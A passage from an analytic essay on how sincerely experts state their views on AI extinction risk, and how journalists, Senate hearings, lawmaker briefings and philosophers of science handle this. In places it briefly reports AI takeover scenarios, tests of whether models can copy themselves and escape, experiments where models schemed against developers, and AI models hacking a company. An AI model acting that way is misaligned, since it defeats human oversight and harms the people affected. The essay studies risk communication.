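Other journalists treated the warnings as marketing or lobbying. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, wrote that the warnings helped companies overstate what their software could do and prepared the ground for protectionist laws. Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, accused two television networks of helping the industry capture its regulators. The two writers agree on little else, since Bode is a fierce critic of the Trump administration and Bonilla writes for a conservative site that looks for liberal bias in the media.

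Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) had already called it self-serving for either side to describe AI as unimaginably powerful, because this made their own work seem all-important. It also said the description was probably true.

In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) declined to guess whether the executives were sincere, but argued that talk of extinction let them avoid addressing the harm AI was already doing. Lennard also noted that AI stocks had fallen during the alarm, which counts against the theory that companies were trying to attract investors.

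A reporter who thinks an AI company would issue warnings whether or not it believed them is right to give them no weight as evidence. But the company would also have reasons to reassure the public regardless of what it believed. Reporters who discount only the warnings will mislead their readers, even if every expert they quote is candid.

Journalists can also distort the record when they retell what an expert said. Bode described Coxon's main concern as software that had already "gone sentient" and escaped control. According to Zeteo, Coxon had told CNN that he was scared by the idea of AI making itself more intelligent, not by what the models could do now. Readers who relied on Bode would have rejected a claim that Coxon hadn't made. But Bode also raised a useful doubt by pointing out that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, which is not long to learn what its executives say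 in private.

Readers who wanted to know whom to believe got little help from either kind of coverage. Linehan (2026) complained in an *Irish Times* column, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, that the coverage left them "uncomfortably short on answers".

### From what people hear to what they believe

None of the studies described here traced an expert's insincere statement to a false belief in a student or newspaper reader, so in the case of AI, that link in Kuran's argument remains an inference. The nearest evidence comes from studies that gave people a message about AI and measured how their views changed.

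At the Harvard lecture event, Soares talked for about 13 minutes and then answered questions and counterarguments from a moderator and the audience. The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates of the risk the most. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about it, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average increase of 12 percentage points. Their confidence rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it.

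The newcomers had started with about the same estimates as everyone else, so the difference emerged during the event. This fits the idea that people with few hard beliefs depend most on whoever is speaking. But good arguments would also have moved them, and some people may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. Soares was also a co-author of the study.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran a larger and better controlled test, described in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025). They randomly assigned more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain to read different headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern. Talk of extinction therefore doesn't seem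 to distract the public as Lennard feared, although it could still take up time in newsrooms and legislatures.

Neither study told people how opinion is divided among AI experts. In 2015, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told Americans that 97 percent of climate scientists agreed that humans were causing climate change. This raised people's estimates of the agreement much more than it raised their own belief in climate change. If the same held for AI, a distorted picture of expert opinion would mislead people mainly about what experts believe and less about the danger.

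The public doesn't simply adopt experts' views. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares how 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the public rated 71 possible developments in AI. The public's average risk score was 34.7 percent, against 19.3 percent for the experts, even though the public thought the developments less likely to happen. People may have taken their fears from films, from the most alarmed experts or from a general distrust of technology companies, but reassuring statements from experts had not made them as calm as the experts were.

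## What do policymakers learn from testimony and briefings?

Legislators can question experts directly, which students and newspaper readers can seldom do. But in two American hearings in 2023, senators asked about the worst dangers of AI and learned little about how seriously experts took them.

### Jason Matheny's "I do not know"

On 8 March 2023, the Senate's homeland security committee heard three witnesses on AI, including Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, a research institute that advises the US government. Before closing the hearing, the committee's chairman, Gary Peters, asked about artificial general intelligence, which he said attracted "a lot of apocalyptic, scary stories". According to the official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he asked at the same time what risks it posed, how likely it was in the near future, and how fast the field was moving.

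Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs a digital-rights group, said she never wanted to make a prediction on a congressional panel. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist, said AGI did not keep him up at night, because more powerful systems would cause the same harms as present ones. He worried about people going to jail because of a software error.

Matheny, who answered last, said, "I do not know, and I think it is a really hard question." He added that some measures would help whether AGI came sooner or later than expected, such as safety standards with outside tests or audits, control over where large amounts of computing power go, and more expertise among policymakers.

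A critic in an online debate about honesty in AI policy argued that Matheny's answer, "I do not know", did not accurately summarise what he believed, and that such answers leave people badly misinformed about expert opinion. But the critic was guessing at Matheny's private view, and initially summarised Peters's question too narrowly, as how concerned people should be about catastrophic risks. Matheny next spoke about whether AGI was near or far, so he was probably answering the part of the question about timing, to which "I do not know" is an honest answer.

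The critic still has a point about what the committee learned, because Matheny could have told senators that other experts feared the danger even if he was unsure about it himself. Citing the 5 percent median from AI Impacts' 2022 survey would have informed them without requiring him to give his own number, although Peters had asked for the witnesses' own assessments.

"I do not know" is also hard to act on. An expert might say it after putting the chance of catastrophe somewhere between 0 and 1 percent, or somewhere between 1 and 40 percent. The second range would justify much more drastic laws, but an official can't tell which one a witness has in mind without asking. Peters closed the hearing without asking Matheny for a range.

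Policymakers can miss even a plain warning. Earlier in the hearing, Matheny told Senator Richard Blumenthal that there was reason to be "especially cautious about open sourcing large language models" that people could misuse. Blumenthal replied as if Matheny had recommended open sourcing. He said that his bill aimed at greater transparency and that "open sourcing certainly is a way of addressing that issue", and nobody corrected him.

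### Sam Altman's worst fear

Two months later, Blumenthal chaired the hearing at which Sam Altman talked about jobs when asked for his biggest nightmare. According to the U.S. Senate transcript, Blumenthal quoted Altman's old warning about superhuman machine intelligence and told him, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Blumenthal said the effect on jobs was his own biggest nightmare and asked whether Altman shared the concern.

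Altman's 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, does not mention jobs. He wrote that an engineered virus was a more certain threat but was unlikely to "destroy every human in the universe" as superhuman machine intelligence could. He thought such a machine would not have to be evil to wipe people out, since it could do so while pursuing an unrelated goal.

At the hearing, Altman did not correct Blumenthal's reading. He said that GPT-4, then his company's newest model, was "a tool, not a creature", and that it would eliminate some jobs but better ones would replace them. He mentioned significant harm to the world after Gary Marcus prompted him, and added that this "could happen a lot of different ways", but did not describe any.

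He was more specific when senators asked him about rules.

| Senator | Question | Altman's answer |
|---|---|---|
| John Kennedy | What rules would you make, supposing that someone might use AI to kill everyone? | A licensing agency, independent audits, and safety tests, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape |
| Mazie Hirono | What kind of licensing scheme do you have in mind? | One for systems approaching AGI, not for present models |
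| Jon Ossoff | Which capabilities should bring a model under the law? | Manipulating people's beliefs or behaviour, or helping to create new biological agents |
| Josh Hawley | Should development pause for six months? | No, but a pause may become necessary if something turns up that developers don't understand |

A senator who put these answers together could infer that Altman feared more than unemployment, since testing whether a model can escape makes little sense unless one thinks it might. But none of the witnesses mentioned human extinction in their answers. Kennedy came closest when he supposed that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone.

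Altman was also vaguer about timing than he was in writing. He told Hirono that AGI might take a long time, and later told Blumenthal that more capable systems were "maybe not super far" away. Later that month, he and his colleagues Brockman and Sutskever published a post, *Governance of superintelligence*, in which they wrote that AI might conceivably exceed experts' skill in most fields within ten years. They opposed trying to stop superintelligence, arguing that this would require something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail. None of this contradicts his testimony, but a senator who read the post would have learned more about his views than one who only attended the hearing.

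Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal said he knew from talking to Altman privately that Altman cared deeply. He also said that greater dangers might be "closer than a lot of people appreciate". Marcus added that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious to someone sitting next to him in a way that television did not convey. Later readers have only the transcript, so they must rely on other people's impressions of what Altman felt.

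The case for calling this knowledge falsification is weak. Blumenthal's question invited an answer about jobs, Altman's old post was public, and Altman signed the statement on extinction two weeks later. He did not correct Blumenthal's misreading of his views, but there is no sign that he planned to leave it uncorrected.

Other witnesses have been blunter. Blumenthal opened the subcommittee's next hearing on AI, in July, by saying that the word he kept hearing from the public was "scary", according to *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*. Stuart Russell, the textbook author, testified at that hearing and warned of catastrophic risks "up to and including human extinction", according to CHAI's summary, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*. Russell founded CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley that works on keeping AI under human control. Senators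 who attended both hearings would have left the second with a much darker picture, mainly because different people had testified.

### Bioweapons in place of takeover

Some advisers in Washington reportedly fear an AI takeover most but base their arguments on AI-designed bioweapons, because officials accept that danger more readily. Biological weapons came up in both 2023 hearings. Altman suggested them to Ossoff as a threshold, and Matheny raised them unprompted in his opening statement, recommending more spending on biodefence. This doesn't show that either man was citing bioweapons in place of another fear. A national-security expert has good reason to worry about engineered pathogens whatever he thinks of takeover.

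An official who hears only about bioweapons still learns that AI could help people do terrible harm, that the companies' own checks may not be enough, and that government needs experts who can test the models. But the official may assume that the danger always requires a malicious human. In a takeover, the AI system itself pursues aims that nobody intended, and the takeover might begin inside the company that built the system, before any terrorist could use it.

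The two dangers call for overlapping but different policies.

| Policy | If the danger is a terrorist using AI | If the danger is the AI itself |
|---|---|---|
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Blocks an important step | Closes one route among many |
| Giving only trusted customers access to a model | Keeps it from most terrorists | Does little if the model is the threat |
| Testing a model before release | Usually early enough | Possibly too late, since the model may be dangerous during training |
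| Tracking large computing centres | Shows who could build a dangerous model | Also helps a government to shut one down |
| Limiting AI that improves AI | Has a weaker case | Addresses the main worry |

Matheny's proposals on audits and computing power would help against both bioweapons and AI takeover, so an adviser could get them passed by talking only about bioweapons. But that omission misleads officials when the two dangers call for different policies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adviser privately puts the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic at 2 percent and of a takeover at 10 percent, but mentions only the pandemic. The official passes a law that cuts the pandemic risk to 0.5 percent and believes that three-quarters of the danger is gone. Adding the adviser's two estimates, the total risk has fallen only an eighth, from 12 to 10.5 percent. If the adviser then asks for a limit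 on AI that improves AI, the official will reasonably wonder why it is needed.

If the adviser is wrong about takeover, the substitution may lead to better laws than candour would. But the official would still have a false idea of what the adviser believes, and so of how many informed people fear a takeover.

Advisers can also misjudge what an official is ready to hear. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that," and said that superintelligence might end up "wiping us completely off the map" and that this could start in as little as three years.

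### What legislators say in private

The dinner suggests that officials may hide their fears too. Soares, who leads the research institute MIRI, wrote about it in 2025, before he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Several members of Congress had praised the book in private, but none would endorse it publicly. If they meant the praise, their silence gave voters and other legislators a misleading picture of opinion in Congress and made it harder for other members to speak.

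Officials face social pressure at private dinners too. Soares admits that people tell him elected officials are probably just saying what they know their supporters want to hear. An official dining with people who fear extinction has a reason to sound frightened, and to be polite about a book they were given. Soares could not name the official or share all the details, so readers cannot compare the remark with what the official says in public.

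Declining to endorse the book is also weak evidence of hidden agreement or hidden doubt. A legislator might share the authors' fear but not their certainty, or might never endorse books. National-security professionals, who don't have to win elections, were less reluctant. Soares and Yudkowsky approached seven, of whom five gave strong praise and one gave a qualified statement. That fits the idea that politicians face particular pressure, but a sample of seven people chosen by the authors is too small and selective to establish it.

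Politicians' on-the-record statements can be just as hard to interpret. An interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Like Matheny, Vance said he didn't know, but he explained that China might not pause. Some of Soares's friends thought this meant Vance was set on racing ahead, while Soares was encouraged that Vance had engaged with the problem at all. Vance may simply have been unsure, as he said.

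### What happens in a briefing

Most of what outsiders know about private briefings comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence. It has an interest in reporting success, though it also reports how little many legislators knew. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI's García Martínez writes that about 80 to 85 percent of the British parliamentarians she met between late 2024 and May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". A parliamentarian assured her that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, "the board will stop it".

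These policymakers had hardly thought about AI, largely because they lacked time and staff, and they don't seem to have been hiding a fear of it. Several said they were often lobbied by technology firms about AI's benefits and were glad to hear about the risks.

García Martínez found that if she simply said AI might cause extinction, lawmakers asked her to prove it. So she began with the 2023 statement on extinction risk and showed them who had signed it. As they read the list, some would say, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." She uses this social proof openly. British lawmakers may therefore have learned something from Altman's signature that American senators did not learn from his testimony. But a list of signatories can't show how many experts declined to sign, or how likely the signatories thought extinction was.

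She also gives lawmakers reasons, explaining that engineers don't write an AI system's abilities line by line and describing experiments in which models schemed against their developers. When some lawmakers object that company bosses exaggerate the danger to attract investment, she replies that scientists and former employees have given the same warning. A lawmaker who follows all this has more than a soft belief, but has still heard evidence chosen by one side.

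She learned not to trust polite reactions, since parliamentarians never tell a visitor that an idea is stupid. She looked at whether they would do something, and one in three publicly supported the campaign. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that 125 politicians had signed the campaign's statement by 5 May 2026. Ninety-three of them sat at Westminster, roughly one in fifteen members of the two Houses, and the rest sat in the devolved legislatures. Allies of ControlAI wrote the assessment, declared the conflict of interest and let the group comment on a draft.

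The success rate also seems to have risen. Over the whole period, about 48.5 percent of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. If a third of the first 70 signed, and there were about 160 in all, then around 60 percent of the later ones signed. Kuran's theory predicts such a rise, because each public signature makes the next one safer. But ControlAI may have improved its pitch, AI may have become more alarming, and the two rates may not measure exactly the same thing.

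Signing the statement commits a politician to less than it might seem. A politician can accept its first sentence, that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a priority, without sharing their fear. The next part is a stronger claim, that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and the last is a call for binding regulation. García Martínez also shows lawmakers a poll in which 87 percent of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. Some signatories may therefore be responding to voters rather than revealing a private fear, and a few may privately think the talk of extinction is overblown.

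ControlAI has since expanded abroad. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) says that by March the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States, and that its work had led to hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. The witnesses Andrea names include people from ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns on AI risk. Canadian legislators who heard mainly from these witnesses could easily overestimate how many researchers expect a catastrophe, just as Peters's committee could have underestimated it.

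Ministers' meetings about AI at Britain's technology department between late 2024 and the end of 2025 included roughly nine industry representatives for every one from outside industry, by lgonza's count. Google and DeepMind had 37 of these meetings, compared with 28 for everyone outside industry. The records don't include what anyone said, and ministers have to meet the industries they regulate.

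All the same, those meetings did not keep the subject of losing control out of ministers' speeches. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that the world must avoid it "at all costs". Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, has signed ControlAI's statement. In March 2026, MPs from three parties proposed a power to shut down data centres and AI systems in an emergency, although the Commons had not considered it by early May. That July, the former MP Luciana Berger, now in the House of Lords, was leading a campaign with ControlAI for the government to treat AI as a threat to national and global security, as reported by Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

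## Is it ever right to hold back one's view of AI risk?

An adviser who talks to officials only about bioweapons may get a useful law passed, but the officials will be wrong about what the adviser fears most. Some people who worry about AI consider this ordinary politics, and others call it lying. Most of the argument is among people who fear a catastrophe, but a safety researcher who has stopped fearing one and hasn't told colleagues faces the same question.

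### The charge of lying

In October 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI start-up Conjecture, published an essay called "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy". They had discussed a halt to AI development with safety researchers, investors and politicians. Too many, they wrote, said that stopping would be ideal but was infeasible, and that they would therefore ask for something milder and keep quiet about the rest. The argument against these people runs roughly as follows:

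1. Many people in AI safety believe that a saner world would already have stopped progress towards AGI, and that there is more than a 10 percent chance that everyone dies if it continues.
2. They don't say this publicly, and they speak much more loudly in favour of milder policies.
3. Listeners predictably conclude that these people think development can safely go on.
4. Hiding a belief in a way that predictably leads others to believe something false is lying, whatever the motive.
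5. Lying in public about grave matters is wrong, and the hope of using one's influence well is not a good enough excuse.
6. It is also bad strategy, because it isolates those who do speak openly.

Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards or pause as its models reach defined levels of danger. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, called its version a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Alfour said AI companies then used this against them, and that people repeatedly told them most of the AI safety community disagreed with them about stopping. If premise 1 is true, those people had learned something false from the public record.

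Leahy and Alfour thought people should be honest even if they expect honesty to make a catastrophe more likely. They also gave practical reasons to doubt that honesty would have that effect. One was that junior staff copy what leaders say, so one prominent person's evasion spreads.

### What the critics replied

The most popular reply objected that "mislead" would have been a fairer word than "lie" in premise 4, since most people would not call it a lie to leave something out. The argument still works with that word, but premise 5 becomes weaker, because many people think lying is worse than misleading by omission. Another critic pointed out that someone who takes iron supplements and doesn't mention it also leaves others with a false belief, and nobody minds. Whether silence is wrong seems to depend on how much the listener needs the information and whether they asked for it. Several people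 who defended keeping quiet agreed that giving a falsely low answer to a direct question would be a lie, which is partly why Jason Matheny's "I do not know" caused an argument.

Critics also defended asking for less than one wants. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, as long as they don't pretend $15 is their ideal. By this standard, an expert can support a scaling policy while preferring a halt. But a listener who hears only about the policy won't know the expert would prefer a halt, so the defence is strongest for experts who have stated their preference somewhere prominent.

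The most damaging objection was that premise 1 is false for many of the people accused. One critic said many of these people thought policies other than a pause could bring the risk below 10 percent. The critic thought good scaling policies, required by a regulator, could bring it below 5 percent. Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, whom Leahy and Alfour had accused of "the loudest silence", replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, but usually added that this would be costly and would probably require clearer evidence of danger. Another critic said they would gladly press a button that stopped all AGI progress for 50 years, but saw no great need for everyone to announce such things. So Leahy and Alfour were right about what some people privately wished for, but hadn't shown that those people were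 concealing it.

Someone can fear an AI catastrophe without supporting a pause. One critic compared AI to climate change, arguing that scientists helped by saying the danger was real, but that pressing them to endorse an end to economic growth did harm. Another recalled the Iranian leftists who confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime and then got a revolution they had not wanted. An expert who puts the chance of disaster at 25 percent, but thinks a badly designed ban could make things worse, is being candid when they decline to call for a halt.

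### Who pays for restraint

One argument for candour doesn't depend on the meaning of "lying". An adviser who keeps quiet about a fear keeps their standing with officials but harms everyone who later relies on the record. That includes students, journalists and other advisers, who now look more eccentric if they voice the same fear. Leahy and Alfour made this point bluntly when they told people who felt trapped by the Overton window, "YOU ARE the Overton window".

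Such advisers might all stay silent even if they would all be better off speaking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of them privately fear a takeover. Each would gain 1 point of satisfaction from speaking freely, but would lose 12 points of influence by being the only one to do so. The loss falls in proportion to the share of the others who speak, reaching zero if they all do. Speaking is therefore worthwhile only if at least 11/12 of the others, or about 92 percent, are open too, so no adviser has a reason to start. This calculation leaves out the harm that their silence does to later learners.

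This is why Leahy and Alfour wanted a coordinated declaration. They imagined ARC and Open Philanthropy announcing that a sane world would stop, then the companies' safety staff saying the same, and then the companies' leaders.

However, candour can also harm others. A clumsy advocate may discredit a good proposal for everyone who supports it, and if an adviser gets a law passed by holding back, everyone benefits. Anyone who counts the harm silence does to others therefore has to count the harm of speaking too. The case for candour is still somewhat stronger, because advisers are poor judges of whether their own restraint is necessary. It protects their careers, which tempts them to overestimate the need for it, and the people it misleads don't know they have anything to complain about.

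The argument applies equally to hidden doubts. Researchers at a safety institute who go along with alarm they don't share keep their friends and funding, but people who learn about AI risk later are worse off for it.

### The defeat of SB 1047

In his June 2025 essay for MIRI, Nate Soares made a more practical case than Leahy and Alfour had. He argued that people respond well to blunt warnings, and that advocates who sound ashamed of their beliefs teach listeners to find those beliefs shameful. One of his examples was SB 1047, the California safety bill that OpenAI opposed in 2024. He described it as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports.

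Soares had urged friends who were drafting the bill to say explicitly that AI could cause extinction, and to include rules strong enough to prevent that. They did not take this advice. The legislature weakened the bill further before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that Soares had been badly wrong, because the bill had been only slightly too controversial and a milder one might have become law.

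Soares drew the opposite conclusion. Senator Ted Cruz had warned that regulation would put the United States behind China, and JD Vance had said that it would entrench the big technology companies. Soares took this to mean that politicians saw SB 1047 as an attempt to control a normal industry, and he thought the people who wrote it had invited the mistake. If people really believed everyone was going to die, he asked, why would they propose annual reports? But neither politician mentions the bill in the remarks Soares quotes, and a bill about extinction might have annoyed them just as much.

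Soares conceded that the evidence "didn't actually discriminate" between the two views. The drafter thought a bill this bold would probably fail, and Soares thought a bill this timid would probably fail, so the veto was about equally likely under either view.

After Soares published, a critic said that a stronger bill than SB 1047 would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched from opposing it to supporting it, since the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against SB 1047 surely would not have. Soares answered that, as far as he could remember, he had expected a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he admitted this could be hindsight. If he remembered correctly, he and the critic were partly judging the bill by different goals. He thought SB 1047 gave everyone the impression that talk of extinction was not respectable and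 that safety reports would more or less solve the problem.

Later events support the drafter on the narrower question of whether watering a bill down can get it passed. In September 2025, Newsom signed a milder AI safety bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. But the veto of the first bill may have helped the second become law, and nobody has tried the blunt bill that Soares wanted.

### Does plain speaking work?

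Soares's main evidence was the praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he and Eliezer Yudkowsky had written without softening their message. He disclosed that they had emailed famous strangers, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, and that few had replied. Most of the elected officials and people working in AI whom they approached declined to comment. They did much better with people they could reach through a friend of a friend, including the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry. Soares couldn't recall any of these approaches failing, but he had stopped keeping a full list.

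Without that list, readers can't tell how persuasive the book was. If it had impressed only one reader in five, 150 requests would still have produced 30 endorsements. The people who declined also matter more than their number suggests, because AI workers know the subject best and elected officials were the people advocates feared alarming. Asking someone to praise a book is also an easier test than a short meeting with a busy official. The endorsements do show that some prominent people with no stake in AI were willing to link their names to a prediction of extinction. That surprised even the drafter of SB 1047, who said it was "slightly breaking" their picture of the Overton window but still wasn't sure that bluntness would have worked in 2023.

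*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) makes a psychological case for restraint. It argues that warnings of extinction often fail because people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle with dangers unconnected to their own lives. It recommends talking about concrete harms instead. An expert could follow this advice without hiding anything, since it concerns emphasis. The Zurich experiment is some evidence against the paper's argument, because headlines about catastrophe did make people more worried about it, although worry isn't the same as action.

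Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 was a larger test for both sides. Fortune (2026) reported that within about 48 hours, Cruz was calling the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister wanted an international treaty on superintelligence. Early in 2025, Cruz had asked Elon Musk about killer robots in a fairly dismissive tone. His change supports Soares's claim that politicians can take blunt warnings seriously. But Fortune also described four earlier episodes of alarm, none of which had drawn such an immediate response from both parties. AI had become much more capable by 2026, and OpenAI's models had hacked another company that July, so the same words might have achieved little two years earlier.

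Open warnings may also frighten people without helping them. Gardels (2026), in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, describes what followed Coxon's post. Amodei used his essay urging a slowdown to promise to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic and to ask for exemptions from competition law so that American companies could slow down together. Musk and Demis Hassabis joined Altman in endorsing the idea in principle. Gardels welcomed a pause but doubted whether the companies could develop adequate safeguards. Amodei's concessions are roughly what a campaigner for candour would hope for. But Coxon may not have caused them, since Amodei wrote that he had been changing his mind for months.

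Much of the public's anxiety about AI predates the insiders' warnings. In October 2025, 53 percent of 1,770 American adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a Politico poll in September 2026 also found a majority accepting the possibility. The warnings therefore didn't create that majority, though they may have intensified people's fear. Anxiety counts against a warning only if the danger is small or nobody can do anything about it, and experts disagree about whether either is true.

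Some listeners distrust candid warnings about AI risk. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, treats the threat of extinction as a story the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. An insider can't easily overcome this suspicion by speaking more plainly, because a plainer warning is also better publicity for the industry.

By then, part of the sequence that Leahy and Alfour imagined had happened. More than a thousand employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and many had added comments under their own names. Fin Moorhouse of Google DeepMind compared the controls that AI needs to the control rods in the first nuclear reactor, and Leo He of Google wanted independent evaluators to judge whether new systems were safe (Deseret News, 2026). The signatories were asking to govern the speed of development, not to end it, and the companies kept launching new models. Speaking openly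 had become much easier, but it hadn't yet led to the extra time that Leahy and Alfour expected.

### Must scientists believe what they publish?

Some philosophers doubt that scientists owe anyone sincerity. In *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, Dang and Bright (2021) describe Zahra, a scientist who develops a bold hypothesis by the best methods of her field. She knows that existing research weighs against the hypothesis and doesn't fully believe it, but she publishes it and argues for it. Later research proves it false. Dang and Bright think she acted as a scientist should.

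One historical case is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued from 1907 to 1912 that X-rays and gamma rays were made of neutral pairs of particles. In a private 1910 letter, he called this only "the best model to be devised at present". The theory was wrong, but it provoked valuable research, and Bragg won a Nobel Prize in 1915 for the work on X-rays and crystals that followed.

Dang and Bright argue that science needs people to pursue rival ideas, most of which will turn out false. Anyone who knows how often past ideas have proved false has reason to doubt their own latest result, so a rule that scientists must believe their conclusions would favour the ignorant and the arrogant. They propose instead that scientists should put forward only conclusions they would be justified in believing if their only evidence were their own properly conducted study and the literature their field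 expects them to know.

This is a good defence of an AI researcher who publishes a speculative safety method, or a speculative argument that AI will be safe, without being convinced by it, but it doesn't justify hiding an unpopular view. Zahra and Bragg add ideas that go against the prevailing opinion, whereas an expert who yields to social pressure withholds one. If science benefits from a variety of hypotheses, as Dang and Bright say, experts have a reason to voice unpopular ones.

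They also limit their claim to what scientists tell other scientists, and say that statements to policymakers are rightly held to a different standard. In practice the audiences overlap. The Proximal Origin paper appeared in a scientific journal and soon shaped what the public thought virologists believed. Reporters often read AI papers on the day they appear, so AI researchers can't assume that only specialists will read their work.

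### Stephen John's case against sincerity

The philosopher Stephen John extends the argument to what scientists tell the public. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, he denies that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, open, honest or transparent. In his account, people learn from science by first trusting that scientific institutions endorse a claim only if it meets the field's standards of evidence, and then accepting the claim because they accept those standards. An individual scientist's private opinion plays no part in this.

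*Scientific deceit* (John 2018) argues that a geologist with creationist beliefs acts properly when reporting what geology has established about the distant past. It also argues that a climate scientist who privately believes, on evidence not yet reviewed, that warming will be worse than feared may act wrongly by saying so as a scientist. James Hansen would call the climate scientist's silence reticence, while John would consider it part of a scientist's job.

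John does forbid what he calls wishful speaking, which is making a claim that falls short of the field's standards for the sake of the good it would do if people believed it, or believed that the speaker did. An epidemiologist speaks wishfully if she declares a vaccine safe without enough evidence, in order to keep vaccination rates up. So does an AI expert who inflates a risk to get a law passed, or plays one down to prevent a panic.

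Moore (2018) compared John's position with a 1961 survey in which about 90 percent of American doctors said they would not tell a patient about a cancer diagnosis. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves. Moore argued that experts often distrust the public with as little reason. People who would keep quiet about AI to spare others anxiety should at least check that their fears about the public are better founded than the doctors' were. Kelsall's *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities* likewise rejects John's view as paternalism.

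Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, argues that John overlooks that people also have to decide to trust scientists over the other voices competing for their attention, and that openness helps scientists earn that trust. She also criticizes one of John's examples, in which a shepherd who sees one wolf shouts that there is a pack, because the villagers will come running only for a pack. John thinks this can be acceptable, since it leads the villagers to the true belief that the sheep are in danger. Figdor replies that it manipulates them just as wishful speaking does. It also wouldn't work for long, because the villagers can see how many wolves there are.

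John's argument is strongest when a field has agreed standards and a body that applies them, as climate science has in the IPCC. AI risk has no comparable standards or body to certify an estimate of catastrophe. When a senator asks a witness how worried they are, the witness has no established finding to report. The senator is asking for the witness's own judgment, so an insincere answer is a false one.

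| What the expert does | Leahy and Alfour's standard | Their critics' standard | John's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention a fear of takeover when nobody asks | A lie, if listeners will assume there is no such fear | Not a lie, though it may mislead | Allowed |
| Campaigns for a second-best law after stating a preference for a halt | Honest | Honest | Allowed |
| Gives a senator a falsely low estimate to seem reasonable | A lie | A lie | Wishful speaking |
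| Gives a falsely high estimate to get a law passed | A lie | A lie | Wishful speaking |

Applied strictly, John's standard would also condemn many sincere estimates. Suppose an expert honestly puts the risk at 20 percent and says so in the hope of getting a law passed. No field has established that figure, and the expert is stating it for its effects. The same is true of an expert who honestly says 0.1 percent to stop the law. Both can avoid the problem by presenting the figure as a personal judgment rather than a scientific result, but then it must be what they actually believe.

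## What would make the public record more reliable?

Asking experts to be candid achieves little if they could lose their jobs for it. Some remedies make it safer to speak, which should lower the suppression rate. Others let readers estimate how much experts are holding back, or provide evidence that readers can use without trusting anyone's sincerity.

### The right to warn

In June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clause, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024). The Hill reported that six of the 13 signatories withheld their names, which suggests they did not feel safe speaking openly.

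The letter asked companies to stop forbidding or punishing criticism about risk, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. It also asked them to tolerate open criticism that doesn't reveal trade secrets, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail. The signatories wanted more protection than ordinary whistleblower law gives, because it mostly covers reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared involved legal conduct. Since an estimate of catastrophic risk is an opinion rather than a secret document, the demands about criticism matter most for the public record.

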